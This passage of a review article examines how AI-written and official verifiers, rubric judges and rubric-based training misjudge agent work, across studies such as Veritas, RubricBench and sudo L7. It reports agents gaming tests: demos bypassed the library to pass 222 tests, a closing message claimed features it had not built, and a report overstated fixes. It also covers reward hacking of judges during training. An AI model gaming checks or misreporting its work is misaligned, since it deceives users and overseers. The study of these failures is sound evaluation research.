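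The principles had the largest effect on τ²-bench. Without them, kappa fell from 0.79 to 0.25, well below OpenCode alone. The model still had the list of evidence and the rule library, and it used them to write more checks, which rejected more correct work. Extra domain knowledge can therefore make a verifier worse if the model turns every relevant rule into a strict requirement.

A good check can work without the official answer by creating problems with known answers. In one of the science tasks, an agent had to write a program that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment included a placeholder that always returned the centre of the plate. OpenCode's verifier ran the program on recordings of an undamaged plate and checked that the answer was a point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. The Veritas verifier simulated damage at three known points and required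 an answer within 3 cm of each. The placeholder failed because its answer was 5.7 cm from the first point.

In one task, the agent had to predict which positions in six protein sequences share an unnamed feature. Qwen Code and Gemini CLI each wrote a verifier that required one exact answer. The models had worked out or guessed that answer wrongly, so both verifiers rejected the only correct solution. Veritas, using the same two models, avoided this mistake by not guessing the answer. It checked little more than the format and whether each position held the right amino acid. It accepted the correct solution and rejected six bad ones, all of which had a missing or damaged answer file. But it didn't check whether the positions had the feature, so a plausible wrong answer that listed only positions with that amino acid would also have passed. The test did not include such an answer.

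The main problem was still that verifiers rejected correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, the Veritas verifiers rejected 97% of runs in which the agent did nothing and 89% of incomplete or damaged solutions, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

### Do official verifiers err the other way?

Zhang and colleagues audited the official verifiers of six benchmarks to decide which verdicts they could trust. They counted a defect only if running a specific solution confirmed it.

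| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept wrong work or reject correct work |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 tasks accept a run with one step missing or one value wrong; in 24 more, doing nothing passes the database check |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to the correct patch with one block of changes removed |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | The judge changes its verdict on identical input in 72 tasks and rejects a correct paraphrase in 47 |
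| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 tasks accept a faulty output |
| TB-Science | 70 | 3 tasks accept a faulty output |

Most of these verifiers were too lenient, and some of their faults resemble those in model-written evaluations. One verifier in Agents' Last Exam searches an analysis script for five text patterns, but a single line of unused code can match all five. This verifier passed a solution whose survival times were random numbers. Another compares total counts after a data transfer and gives full marks even when every transaction belongs to "unknown customer".

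However, the method was better at finding leniency than strictness, because removing part of a correct patch can only reveal that a verifier accepts incomplete work. On Terminal-Bench, the official verifier rejected the reference solution in 22 of 66 tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute these rejections to their own environment and exclude them. They may be right, but this also removes the cases where excessive strictness would be easiest to see. The τ²-bench audit was more balanced because it included correct solutions with harmless differences from the reference, all of which the official verifier accepted. The judge in MCP-Atlas was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It should accept numbers within 5% of the right value, but it rejected values 4% off in 100 tasks and accepted values 6% off in 40.

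Official verifiers may also be more lenient because of how people develop them. Benchmark authors usually have a reference solution and can run it before release, which would expose any verifier that rejects everything. A missing requirement is harder to notice, because the reference solution passes whether or not the verifier checks for that requirement. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers also err slightly towards leniency once the ones that reject everything are removed.

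Running the reference solution isn't enough to rule out wrong rejections, though. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which agents repaired scientific software that no longer runs and rebuilt engineering programs from specifications. The researchers graded the results with hidden verifiers and later found 28 defects in the grading. Of these, 24 caused correct work to be rejected and only two caused wrong work to be accepted. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one of the 28 cases.

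Many of these verifiers took their expected values from a reference program, so that program's own output always matched. In one case, three models produced identical currency figures that differed from the reference, which used a scale factor the specification never mentioned. Agreement between models is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the reference is wrong. In another case, four models agreed on an area that differed from a correct reference, because the program that generated the shape had repaired it before measuring and the grading program had not. Liu and colleagues also solved each case by the method the specification prescribed, and found four error limits that this method could not meet.

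The two wrong acceptances were serious. In one, three grading criteria gave full marks for passing at least 90% of the cases, so a circuit design tool could pass with 12 of 13 designs right, even if there was proof that the thirteenth was wrong. The other involved a fluid simulation task whose specification included the exact solutions to some problems. A 134-line program copied those formulas, did no simulation, and reported its error as zero. After the researchers renamed one of its output fields, it passed every check, because the verifier accepted the reported error without recalculating it.

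The ratio of 24 to 2 probably overstates how much more often these verifiers reject good work than accept bad work. When a strong model fails unexpectedly, researchers have a reason to examine the verifier, but a wrong acceptance looks like an ordinary success. Liu and colleagues used a coding assistant throughout the project, so the defects may include both human and model errors.

Whether a verifier wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts work seems to depend on what its author had to guess. Verifiers tend to reject good work when the author has no correct solution to run and turns one expected method, format or value into a requirement. They tend to accept bad work when they check for keywords, a plausible format or the agent's own figures. A developer can find verifiers that reject everything by running them on a reference solution. To find the other faulty verifiers, the developer also needs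 a correct solution that uses a different method and several wrong ones that each break a single requirement.

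## How does a rubric decide which defects get reported?

A rubric affects which defects a judge looks for and where it can record the ones it finds. Suppose a customer asks a coffee chain's ordering agent what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent should check the cart for dairy before placing the order. If it doesn't and the judge detects the omission, the rubric needs a place to record a safety problem.

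Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent whose judge had no such place. The agent takes orders in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore, and its judge gives a pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalization. The judge filed the allergy case under brand voice.

A program generated the test conversations, most of which had five to nine customer messages. Human reviewers read the full transcripts and tool calls and counted a fault as a *pattern* only if it recurred. They confirmed 30 patterns, and the rubric had no category for 15 of them.

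| Area | Patterns | Category in the judge's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| State, such as what the cart contains | 8 | None |
| Knowledge and tools | 8 | Partly covered by intent |
| Brand voice | 7 | Brand voice |
| Guardrails, such as confirming before ordering | 3 | None |
| Recovery after a conversation goes off course | 2 | None |
| Safety, such as allergens | 2 | None |

### Noticing a defect, recording it and acting on it

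Zhang, Wang and Lei's headline results are for the system's *gate*, the automatic check that decides whether a conversation passes. The gate caught 2 of 9 patterns in one batch (22%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 55%) and none of 23 defects in a batch of 100 conversations (0%, 95% confidence interval 0% to 14%). Both samples are too small to estimate recall precisely, especially the first.

A defect can get past an LLM-based evaluator because the judge model doesn't detect it, because the rubric has no category for it, or because nothing acts on what the judge records. A better model might help with the first problem but not with the other two.

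The logs from another 220 conversations help separate these causes. The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of them. A keyword search found that 114 of these notes concerned confirmation or the cart, and the judge had filed 113 of those under brand voice. The gate passed all 220 conversations. It fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, doesn't reply or breaks a hard-coded rule, and it doesn't use the judge's scores or notes. In an older set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, every time because the agent hadn't replied.

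The 0% therefore measures the gate and is almost no evidence about the judge, since a judge that noticed every defect would have got the same result. The 22% is harder to interpret. Zhang, Wang and Lei attribute it to the gate, but the conversation numbers place that batch inside the later one, where the gate failed nothing. The two patterns may instead come from a separate log that collects the judge's failing scores.

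The missing categories can't fully explain the 0% either. If the gate had read the scores, it could have blocked a conversation that failed on brand voice, even if the real fault was in the cart. But the wrong label may send the cart defect to the person who looks after the agent's tone.

Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude that the judge often detects the defects, but they didn't match its notes to confirmed defects. A keyword can identify a note's topic without the note being correct. Two annotators who couldn't see the judge's output labelled a separate sample of 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, for a total of 16 different conversations (20%). The judge wrote notes on 57% of the 220 conversations. If the two sets are similar, at most about a third of the notes concern a conversation in which either annotator would find a defect.

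The annotators each missed some defects, so the judge may be right more often than their annotations suggest. But if the developers made every note block a conversation, the gate would stop more than half of the conversations, possibly including many sound ones. Zhang, Wang and Lei propose adding the missing categories and connecting the scores to the gate, but haven't tested either change. They expect the new categories to improve the labels more than the recall of faults that span several messages, because a judge can find those faults only by comparing the cart at different points in the conversation.

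### Estimating the true defect rate

A developer who knows how often an evaluator is wrong can use the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, published in 1978 for screening tests, to estimate the true defect rate from the share of conversations the evaluator flags. The correction uses the evaluator's *sensitivity*, another name for recall, and its *specificity*, the share of sound conversations it passes.

Some flags are correct and others are false alarms:

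flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, and it flags 160 of 1,000 conversations. The estimated true rate of faulty conversations is (0.16 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.11 ÷ 0.55, or 20%. At that rate, the judge would flag 120 of the 200 faulty conversations and 40 of the 800 sound ones, for a total of 160.

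If the same judge flagged nothing, the formula would give −0.05 ÷ 0.55, an impossible rate of −9%. The formula gives no answer for the ordering agent's gate. This gate can't flag quality defects, so it would flag nothing whether 1% or 90% of conversations had one. Its sensitivity to these defects is 0 and its specificity is 100%, so the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0.

If an evaluator is known to catch 60% of faulty conversations and flags none of 100, the true rate of faulty conversations is probably below 5%. Zhang, Wang and Lei's more general conclusion, that nothing about the true rate can be inferred from zero flags, is therefore too strong. It holds only when the evaluator can't detect the defects, or when nobody knows whether it can.

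They also calculate that a flagged rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. This assumes a sensitivity of about 20%, which they base on the share of recurring patterns caught rather than the share of faulty conversations caught. They also had to assume the specificity, so the range is only an illustration.

### Changing the criteria but not the work

The ordering study covers one rubric, so it can't show how many more defects a different rubric would catch. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, using 72 security reports on 12 invented cloud systems. Of the reports, 24 were correct and 48 each had one planted flaw, such as a missed finding or an exaggerated risk. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same reports with different lists of yes-or-no checks, and a report passed only if it met every check on the list.

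| Checks | Correct reports passed | Flawed reports caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2 written by hand | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| 4 written by hand | 95.8% | 74.0% |
| 6 written by hand | 95.8% | 100% |
| 12 written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.2% | 100% |

Without a list, Sonnet passed every report that had missed a finding, while Opus passed 75% of them and the smaller Haiku 83%. The prompt had not asked the judges to consider completeness. Similarly, Mohammadi's support-desk judge overlooked most bad lookups until it was told to check each step.

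The 100% for six checks doesn't predict how well a checklist would catch unknown flaws, because its author wrote the checks with the planted flaws in mind. But the first three rows show how much a judge's recall can depend on what the checklist mentions.

Opus's checks failed nearly every correct report because they required things the task hadn't asked for, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Small error rates also add up when a report must pass every check. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct reports and the errors are independent, only about 60% of correct reports pass all ten (0.95¹⁰). On a related set of 108 reports, allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. This allowance would also pass any flawed report that fails only one check.

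Asgari and colleagues measure how useful each check is by dividing each rejection equally among the checks that caused it. Each check's share is its *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory. When three checks reject a report, each gets a third of the credit if the report was flawed, or a third of the blame if it was correct. A check has a *unique catch* when it is the only one to reject a flawed report, so deleting that check would let the report pass.

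Models that revised rubrics without seeing any human grades deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had a unique catch and only 2 had ever helped to reject a correct report, so the revisions removed many useful checks and very few harmful ones.

Asgari and colleagues argue that an evaluation's strictness depends far more on the rubric than on the judge. With the six handwritten checks, all three judges passed 96% to 100% of correct reports. But all three are Claude models, and in Dücker and colleagues' banking test, GPT-6.1-Sol rejected more than twice as much sound work as Gemini 3 Flash under the same criteria. The choice of judge also matters more when the criteria are vague. When a report needed a 5 on a general scale of 1 to 5 to pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports and Opus passed 79.2%.

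### Criteria from experts and from models

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written by experts and by models on 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. The experts wrote yes-or-no criteria from each instruction without seeing the answers. Each judge model chose between the two answers with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the experts' rubric. The table gives accuracy for four of the seven models tested.

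| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

In one example, a user asks how much $120,000 would grow to in 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The experts' rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. Coding agents similarly checked something easy instead of what the user needed when they counted verbs in an itinerary.

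Longer model-written lists still missed many of the experts' criteria. Three systems that wrote 13 to 15 criteria per task included only 40% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and 69% to 76% of the criteria they wrote matched none of the experts'. A criterion the experts left out isn't necessarily wrong, but the experts' criteria seem to be better, because Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate when it used them. It was right 58.0% of the time with its own full rubric, 75.4% with just two of the experts' criteria chosen at random, and 85.3% with eight.

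The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use, because Zhang, Zhou and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer is longer or better formatted. The judges compared written answers, not files or databases.

Having a model expand an expert's criteria can also do harm. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, adding concrete examples to the criteria raised the judge's agreement with people by 2% to 4%, but letting a model expand the wording lowered it by 15% to 20%. A model-written rubric can even be worse than none. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% to 42.9% when it used one.

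### Criteria that nobody wrote

Judges can depart from a good rubric. In one *RubricBench* case, a criterion required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer didn't provide it, then chose that answer for its better explanation. In another case, both answers met every criterion, and the judge chose one for "healthy hydration practices", which the rubric didn't mention.

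When a rubric doesn't rank its requirements, judges also have to decide for themselves which matter most. Suppose one summary of the refund table covers every region but is too long, and another is short but omits a region. A rubric that requires both completeness and brevity doesn't determine which summary is better.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1-sol on 200 pairs of answers in which each answer was better than the other on at least one criterion. The model saw each pair in both orders and chose a winner in 176 of the 400 comparisons (44%). In 119 of those 176, its output didn't state what priority it had applied. When instructed to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, it never named one. It also got all 400 comparisons without a conflict right under both instructions, so the rule hadn't made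 it stop choosing winners in general. The explicit prompt also changed the output format, which could have contributed to the difference. Choosing a winner despite a conflict may be reasonable, but developers can't check the priority behind the choice if the output doesn't state it.

A rule for combining criteria doesn't help if the judge assesses the individual criteria differently from people. Pan and colleagues also used 23 pairs of answers for which four people had given identical assessments, finding each answer better on at least one criterion. Under the same explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 comparisons. It followed the rule every time, but in those 16 comparisons it judged that the criteria did not favor different answers.

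Some weak judges' verdicts may depend little on whether the work meets a criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B judged pairs of responses, one meant to meet a criterion and the other to violate it. Its verdict changed correctly between the two in only 37.7% of pairs. Another small model wrote the responses, so some pairs may not have differed as intended. Current frontier judges may also do much better.

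### Do longer rubrics make better judges?

More checks helped in the security test because each one covered a real flaw. Asgari and colleagues got a different result with general-purpose checks on 160 responses from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked whether each response was faithful to its sources. Sonnet was again the judge.

| Checks | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught |
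|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 41.2% | 95.0% |

Going from three checks to ten caught 2.5 percentage points more of the unfaithful responses but wrongly rejected 36 points more of the faithful ones. About half of the 40 faithful answers to questions failed the strictest check, which prohibited any conclusion that the source doesn't directly support. Answering a question from several passages usually takes some inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

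When the judge read the same ten checks as a paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful responses. It could treat a borderline inference as minor, whereas under the checklist that inference was a reason to reject the response. But a judge that weighs everything together can also pass a response with a serious defect, as the judge that accepted incomplete code did.

A judge's verdict on one criterion can also change with the other criteria it assesses at the same time, even for the same response, according to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). Judging each criterion in a separate call would avoid this. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites a study of essay scoring and instruction following in which separate calls tended to help and more complex rubrics hurt. But separate calls can be expensive, as AutoRubric's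 were on the banking tasks.

If a question has a correct answer, giving it to the judge may be more useful than giving detailed criteria. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of two models grade exam answers to twelve questions. Agreement among these judges was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither, on a scale where 1 means it makes no difference which judge grades an answer. Scores also rose by about 7 points out of 100 when the judges had neither.

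No humans graded these answers, so the test shows that the judges agreed with each other, not that they were right. The method also suits exam questions better than much of the work agents do, because a requirement such as writing a useful summary has no official answer.

### Learning the criteria from graded work

People often can't write a complete rubric in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners graded a model's output and used a tool called EvalGen to turn their criteria into automatic checks. Five of them wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. The study calls such changes during grading *criteria drift*. For example, two people first required every name the model extracted from a tweet to be a proper noun, but after seeing more results, they decided it was enough if most were.

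Drift can improve a rubric, because reading real output exposes faults that the rubric's author didn't foresee. It can also lower the standard to what the model produces, as may have happened with the proper nouns. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people added criteria after reading output, particularly about formatting and readability. This raises the question of whether such changes reflect the evaluators' real priorities or just the examples they saw.

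Even pass-or-fail grades can help a model find a missing criterion. Asgari and colleagues showed Opus the judge's verdicts on 36 graded security reports and let it revise the judge's checklist. Opus made advice on repairs optional and added an open question about whether the report covered every other real weakness in the system. With the revised list, the judge caught every report that omitted a weakness from outside the planned scenario. When models later revised the list without human grades, they deleted the open question as too vague, and the share caught fell to between 8% and 25%. There were only 12 such reports, one for each system. The question also worked only because the judge could compare each report with a full inventory of the system.

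Agreement between judges can't replace human grades. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested rubrics that a model had clarified without seeing human grades, and found that judges using them agreed more with each other but no more with people.

In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) used human grades at every stage to build a rubric for coding agents' work. They started with the reasons people had given for preferring one piece of work to another. Of these explanations, 58.5% mentioned whether the requested functions were there, and 33.8% whether the program ran. Experts turned the reasons into 11 criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2. Two developers graded the same work independently, and the researchers clarified the criteria until the two mostly agreed. A third person then set the reference scores after reviewing the work and both sets of grades.

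A judge given this rubric still didn't match the human reference scores well enough, so Shi, Jie and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions over several rounds, specifying what evidence to inspect and where one score ends and the next begins. They kept the human scores fixed throughout.

The tuned judge agreed with the reference on whether work was unusable (a score of 0) or at least partly usable (1 or 2) in 93.0% of cases, about the same as the two developers' 92.9%. Its Cohen's kappa on the exact scores was 0.17, much lower than the developers' 0.54. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when most of the work gets the same score.

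This comparison favored the developers, because the person who set the reference had read their grades. Without the reference, kappa was 0.34 between the two developers and 0.14 between the judge and the developers, so the judge still did considerably worse. Shi and colleagues measured this on only 56 pieces of work, apparently the same ones they had used to tune the judge, so agreement on new work could be even lower.

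Agreement with the reference also varied by criterion. The judge came close to the developers on software architecture, with a kappa of 0.39 to their 0.40. Its kappa was much lower than theirs, 0.19 versus 0.53, on whether the work does what the user asked, the criterion with the most weight in the final score.

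## What happens to the work when the agent knows what will be checked?

A judge finds more of the defects that its rubric mentions. An agent that can run the checks while it works may likewise put its effort into whatever they cover. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) examined this in *Building to the Test* by giving coding agents the same job with and without access to the tests used to grade their work.

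The agents had to rebuild a data table, a web component in which users can sort columns, select rows and change column widths. The original is part of Microsoft's Fluent UI and runs on React, a framework for building web pages. Working from its full source code, the agents had to reproduce its behaviour in Angular, another framework, as a library that other developers could use in their own applications. They were told to produce "standalone, reusable building blocks" and not "monolithic demos".

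A program graded the result with 222 tests that operate the table in a browser, for example by clicking a column header and checking the order of the rows. The original passes all 222. To run the tests, somebody has to build a demo application that displays the table. The demo is supposed to call the library, but the sorting tests also pass if the demo sorts the rows with its own code.

Ma and colleagues used GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each did the job three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total:

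- *No tests:* the agent was told to verify its work but had no access to the 222 tests.
- *Tests with a warning:* the agent could run the tests whenever it liked and saw their names and results but not their code. Its instructions described them as a development aid and "not as the goal".
- *Tests without the warning:* the agent had the same access but less guidance. It was to stop once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

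The researchers then examined four parts of each library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. The last column counts the parts that the demo handled with its own code instead of the library's. Each cell lists the results of the three runs in order.

| Model | Condition | Tests passed, of 222 | Parts that bypassed the library, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
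| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests with a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | No tests | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests with a warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Eleven of the twelve runs with access scored 221 or 222, but in seven of those eleven the demo bypassed the library for at least one part. Of the 20 parts bypassed in all, 12 had library code that the demo never used, and the other 8 had no working code in the library. One GPT run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, but its closing message listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" as implemented. A developer who wanted this table in another application would have to extract the code from the demo.

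The zeros for the runs without tests are less informative than they look. Those agents delivered no demo that the tests could use, so Ma and colleagues wrote one for each library and made it call the library wherever possible. One of the Claude libraries also lacked arrow-key navigation, although the audit does not count it as missing.

### Disabling the library

To find the bypassed parts, the researchers traced whether the demo's code called the library. They then checked the result by replacing the main function in each part they tested, such as the one that stores a column's new width, with one that does nothing. If the demo relies on that function, some tests should fail.

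Two of the runs that scored 222, one by Claude and one by GPT, had passed all 29 resizing tests. With the resizing function disabled, Claude's run passed only 17, while GPT's still passed all 29 because its demo calculated the widths itself. Disabling the other 11 unused parts didn't change the score either. As a control, disabling three parts that the demos did use caused between 7 and 15 tests to fail.

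This is strong evidence that the unused code contributed nothing to the score. It doesn't show that the code was faulty, because nobody ran the tests on a demo that called it. The evidence that the good runs used their libraries is weaker. Ma and colleagues disabled only 2 of the 16 parts in the four Claude runs with a perfect score and no bypassed parts. For the other 14, they traced the code, which counts a part as used if the demo calls it at all, even if the demo also duplicates some of that part's work.

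### More complete behaviour, fewer tests of their own

Access to the tests made the agents' work more complete. Without it, the libraries failed 33 to 74 of the 222 tests. One Claude run without access considered testing the table in a browser but decided its own tests were sufficient, and its library failed 33. Four Claude runs with access passed every test with a library that appears to work as intended, so access does not inevitably lead agents to build only to the tests.

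Some of the improvement may have come from other differences between the conditions. Claude worked for 17 to 27 minutes without the tests and 65 to 221 minutes with them, running them 35 to 114 times. Agents with the tests also received the original's demo pages, which show how each feature should look and behave.

Access to the tests also changed how the agents checked their own work. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files in each run without access, but neither Claude nor GPT wrote any in their six runs each with access. The checking wasn't necessarily worse as a result, because the agents' own tests had missed much of the interactive behaviour, just as the tests agents write unprompted during bug repair often miss the bug. But the 222 tests belonged to the researchers, so anyone who took over a library built with access would receive no tests with it.

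Claude's libraries were also less ready to publish when it had the tests. All three runs without the tests included the file that Angular needs to package a library, but none of the six runs with the tests did. Ma and colleagues attribute part of this difference to Claude choosing different tools to set up the project.

### How far do these runs generalise?

GPT bypassed the library in five of its six runs with access, and Claude in two of its six. Claude never did so when its instructions included the warning, but GPT did in both warned runs in which it used the tests. In one run without the warning, GPT wrote early on that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests it deliberately narrowed the job.

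In the sixth GPT run, the agent never used the tests. It opened the test tool's help page once, built a library in about nine minutes and stopped. On a demo the researchers wrote, the library passed 161 tests, about as many as the libraries from the runs without access to the tests. Ma and colleagues conclude that agents go wrong because they use the tests, not merely because they have them. That may be right, but this agent also built no demo, so it had nowhere to put duplicate code.

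With three runs per condition, these comparisons are weak. Even if the warning made no difference, both of Claude's affected runs would fall in the condition without it one time in five. The difference between the two models could also be chance. The study covers only one task, which makes this fault unusually easy to commit because the tests can only run on a demo. Ma and colleagues therefore claim to have shown that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

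### Which check would have separated the good runs from the bad?

The disabling test identifies unused code, but someone first has to find the right function in each library, and if a part is missing, there is nothing to disable. A more direct check would be to write a new demo that uses only the delivered library and run the 222 tests on that demo. A missing part would fail, and a part that the agent's own demo had ignored would pass only if it worked. Ma and colleagues did this for the libraries that came without a demo, but not for those whose demos bypassed them.

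It takes some effort because each agent had designed parts of its library differently. The researchers needed a separate demo for each library, ranging from 1,240 to 3,392 lines. The person writing the demo can also supply behaviour that the library lacks. An early version of one demo did this for keyboard navigation, and correcting it lowered the score from 170 to 148. If the task specified exactly how applications should call the library, one demo could serve for every run.

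An agent with access to this check might still ignore everything the check doesn't cover, such as packaging or documentation. But to pass, the agent would have to deliver a library that another application can use, which is what the task asked for.

### Failing with working code

Some requirements can't be tested by running the code. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 60 software tasks in which working code is often not enough to pass. Senior engineers wrote each task and its rubric, which the agent never sees. In one task, a user asks for a spelling correction in a server configuration file. The correction is trivial, but deploying it could replace the component that distributes traffic between servers, so one rubric criterion is whether the agent warns the user.

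An agentic judge, GPT-6 Sol, reads the trajectory, inspects and runs the code, and treats test results as evidence rather than as the score. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the two highest severity levels. Of the 374 criteria in those levels, 203 (54%) do not concern whether the code works. Many of those 203 concern whether the agent checked its work, questioned a mistaken assumption or reported accurately what it had done.

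Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, at 52.2% of attempts, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 50.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 46.1% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 33.9%. Of the 19 models, 13 passed 18.9% or less. Heiner and colleagues don't report how many attempts failed only on criteria unrelated to working code, so it's unclear how much those criteria lowered the pass rates.

A rough calculation shows how much the criteria beyond working code could lower pass rates. The tasks have just over six required criteria each on average. An agent with a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, would pass about 52% of attempts. If only the criteria on working code counted, about three per task, the same agent would pass about 74%. The pass rates are also low because each task was built around something a frontier model had got wrong.

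The individual cases show what a test suite would have missed. A user of a charitable-giving app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. Opus 5.5 built one, with a new database structure and 267 passing tests, even though the app already had this feature and Opus had come across its code. In another task, Opus repaired more of a dataset's fraud labels than Sonnet, but it failed because its report began "I've fixed the fraud labeling" when known problems remained. In its report, Sonnet listed what it had fixed and what it couldn't fix without the actual data.

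The judge's reliability is harder to assess. In a study of 293 verdicts, three models agreed with an engineer 85% to 86% of the time, about as often as a second engineer did. But GPT-6 Sol was not one of the three. When all three models agreed, the engineers also saw their verdict before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement rate. And because an attempt fails if it fails a single criterion, small error rates add up, as they did with the security checklists. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, and Heiner and colleagues also consider gaps that small to be within the range of chance.

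### Training a model on rubric scores

Agents on sudo L7 can't aim at the rubric because they never see it. A model trained on rubric scores doesn't usually see the rubric either, but it learns what earns points. It writes several answers to each question, a judge marks which criteria each answer meets, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual score is a weighted sum:

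score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

The 2026 studies of this kind of training mostly use models that answer questions in writing, not agents that deliver files or code. They show two ways the score can rise without the answers getting better.

One problem is that the model learns to benefit from the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions and had a panel of three frontier models recheck the training judge's verdicts. When GPT-4o-mini judged the medical answers, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it newly marked as met early in training and 65% later on. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar comparison to monitor training, regrading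 the model's answers every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another model family.

The other problem is that the rubric leaves things out, and a better judge can't fix that. Mahmoud and colleagues compared medical answers from the original model with answers from the version trained under GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7:

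| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and only about 9% was on errors or content it should avoid. After training, the model met 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. The overall rating fell despite the gain on the first kind.

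Even without the rubric, the panel's verdicts were not entirely neutral. Its instructions told it to rate conciseness, among other qualities, and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. Different instructions might have produced a smaller decline.

### Adding up points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar decline using physician-written criteria that played no part in training. After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, its score on detailed criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became about four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that advice to seek care not be buried in the text.

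The paper attributes much of the decline to scoring answers by adding up points. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and one requires the answer to recommend urgent care. An answer that omits this loses a tenth of the score but can make up the loss by including one more piece of optional advice. The researchers grouped the criteria so that each group earned points only if every criterion in it was met. With the wording unchanged, this raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the points lost during training. Making the answers 42% shorter without grouping the criteria raised the score only to 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the decline.

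The researchers' full method also rewrites each group and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. It scored 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The untrained model earned its higher score with cautious answers that met few of the detailed criteria, so it was not better in every respect.

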